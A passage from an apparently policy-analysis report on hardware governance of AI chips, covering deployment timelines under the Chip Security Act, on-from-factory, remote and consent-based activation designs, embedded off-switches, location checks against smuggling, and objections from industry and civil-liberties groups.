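None of these estimates covers the time until most chips are in use and somebody acts on their reports. The four years for deployment look like an allowance for replacing hardware. If "sufficiently widespread" means 90%, four years implies that the stock of chips multiplies by about 1.8 each year. If it multiplies by 2.5, deployment takes about 2.5 years and the total falls to between 4 and 6.5 years. The published figure therefore probably overstates how long it will take to get the hardware in place, but it could greatly understate how long it will take before the hardware is used.

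The legal process may take longer than the engineering. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, though it may decide not to require them. If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and the department used all its time, the requirement would start at the end of 2030. With capacity abroad growing 2.5-fold a year, 90% of it would have the mechanism by mid-2033.

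Estimates also depend heavily on the mechanism. Ansari sorts 20 proposals by readiness and finds that those a treaty needs most, such as tamper-proof metering, are the least mature. A 2024 RAND report, which Ansari summarises, suggested that makers could adapt the H100's existing activity counters for governance. This is the cheapest way to build a meter, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheat, because the counters were designed for debugging.

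Ansari also sees a deadline. Hardware rules are practical while a few countries control the manufacture of advanced chips, and that control may not outlast the development of the hardware. This favours putting the hardware in early, even before governments have agreed what to do with it.

### Three designs

A manufacturer can ship a governance feature switched on, ship it switched off with a way to activate it remotely, or ship it switched off and leave the operator to decide whether to turn it on.

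| | On from the factory | Dormant, activated remotely | Dormant, activated with consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Use can rise as fast as the hardware spreads | Weeks for connected chips, and possibly never for the rest | Weeks with strong leverage, and years or never without it |
| Risk of abuse | Low for a signature check, high for a licence that can stop the chip | High, because an outsider can change a chip after its sale | Low |
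| Security | Constant use exposes faults early | Mostly untested, and attackers will want the activation key | Some testing, but operators can leave out chips they want to hide |
| Trust abroad | Depends on what the feature does | Lowest | Highest |

Remote activation, an obvious way to keep open the option of using a security feature later, works worst against the operators it is meant for. The activation message has to reach the GPU through the operator's network and server, so an operator who wants the feature off can block the message or refuse the firmware update. Cooperative operators would install the update if Nvidia asked, so remote activation adds little in their case.

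A maker can design a chip to stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, so that blocking messages to the chip would not keep it running. That check has to be on when the chip leaves the factory. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip that each check for a current authorisation before letting essential circuits run. Ansari says each block has under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

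The mechanism therefore takes up an acceptable amount of space on the chip, but the power to stop the chip is dangerous. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that several parties might have to approve each authorisation cryptographically, so that no single government or thief could misuse the system. However, if five governments all had to approve every renewal, any one of them could shut down every chip by refusing. Requiring only three of the five approvals would raise the number of refusals needed to three.

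Voluntary reporting works better than the TPM record suggests if nearly all honest owners take part. In June 2025, CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let owners prove that their chips were not in China. Suppose a country has imported a million GPUs, and smugglers have moved 20,000 of them elsewhere, where they don't report their location. If 95% of the honest owners' GPUs report, 69,000 GPUs don't, and 29% of those are smuggled. If only half of the honest owners' GPUs report, 510,000 don't, and 4% of those are smuggled. Inspectors could work with a list of the non-reporting GPUs in the first case but would learn almost nothing from one in the second.

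The best design depends on the security feature. Makers should ship chips with the ability to sign identity and firmware reports already turned on, since a chip reveals nothing until someone requests a report. Location checks can start with consent, backed by Nvidia's power to refuse sales. Only a licence that can stop the chip would bind a hostile operator, but it is also the feature foreign buyers have the best reason to fear.

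### Objections and replies

Chip makers object that the technology is unproven. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes "blanket mandates" for it. The CCIA and other trade associations wrote to Congress asking for a joint evaluation with NIST, the US standards agency, before any legal requirement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls the associations' position a "Catch-22" because, it says, they also want proof at global scale before anyone deploys the technology at that scale.

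The TPM record supports the industry's worry about untested features, but it also suggests that features stay untested while they remain optional. CSET proposes a sensible compromise in which companies first choose their own method and BIS decides after a test period whether to mandate one. Activision took a similar approach, sending players notices for ten months before it restricted anyone.

CSET found that only physical inspections and checks based on signal delay were good enough to start with. Feldgoise told Tavenner that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. But CSET also says location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

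Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, since a location check can't show who is using the chip. This is a good objection to treating location as proof of honest use, but a weaker objection to using it to find leads, because a chip in the wrong country deserves an investigation whoever is using it.

Foreign trust is a more serious problem. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a mandate would make American chips look like instruments of the US government. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology disagree. According to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, they wrote to Congress that the bill would make American chip makers more competitive,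 though their business gives them an interest in tracking rules.

Security hardware can draw distrust even without a mandate. In 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its chips could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips had a remote shutdown function, but buyers can't easily check. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique is enough to verify that a chip contains only what its maker says it does. A published feature that buyers can see working should worry them less than a dormant one they have to take on trust.

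Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to controls that can disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent". That objection does not apply to the consent design. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the company cites the Clipper Chip as a warning. The US government promoted this encryption chip from 1993, with spare keys held for investigators. Civil-liberties groups fought it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the spare-key system and keep the encryption. Criminals would therefore have escaped the control, leaving honest users with the risk of stolen keys.

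Civil-liberties groups raised a similar concern that companies and governments would find new uses for the TPM once it was in every machine. Supporters of AI chip rules reply that the rules concern data centres, not people's homes. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Chip Security Act's backers stress its narrow focus on data-centre GPUs. A delay check also reveals only a rough location and nothing about the data on the chip.

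That reply is convincing for the current proposals, but later ones could extend to consumer chips. CNAS itself wrote in 2024 that "some limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs may be useful" if the United States ever restricts their export. Putting such a mechanism in gaming PCs would revive the dispute over Palladium almost unchanged. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting the mandate to data-centre chips in law and requiring a new vote to extend it, but a later Congress could still approve an extension.
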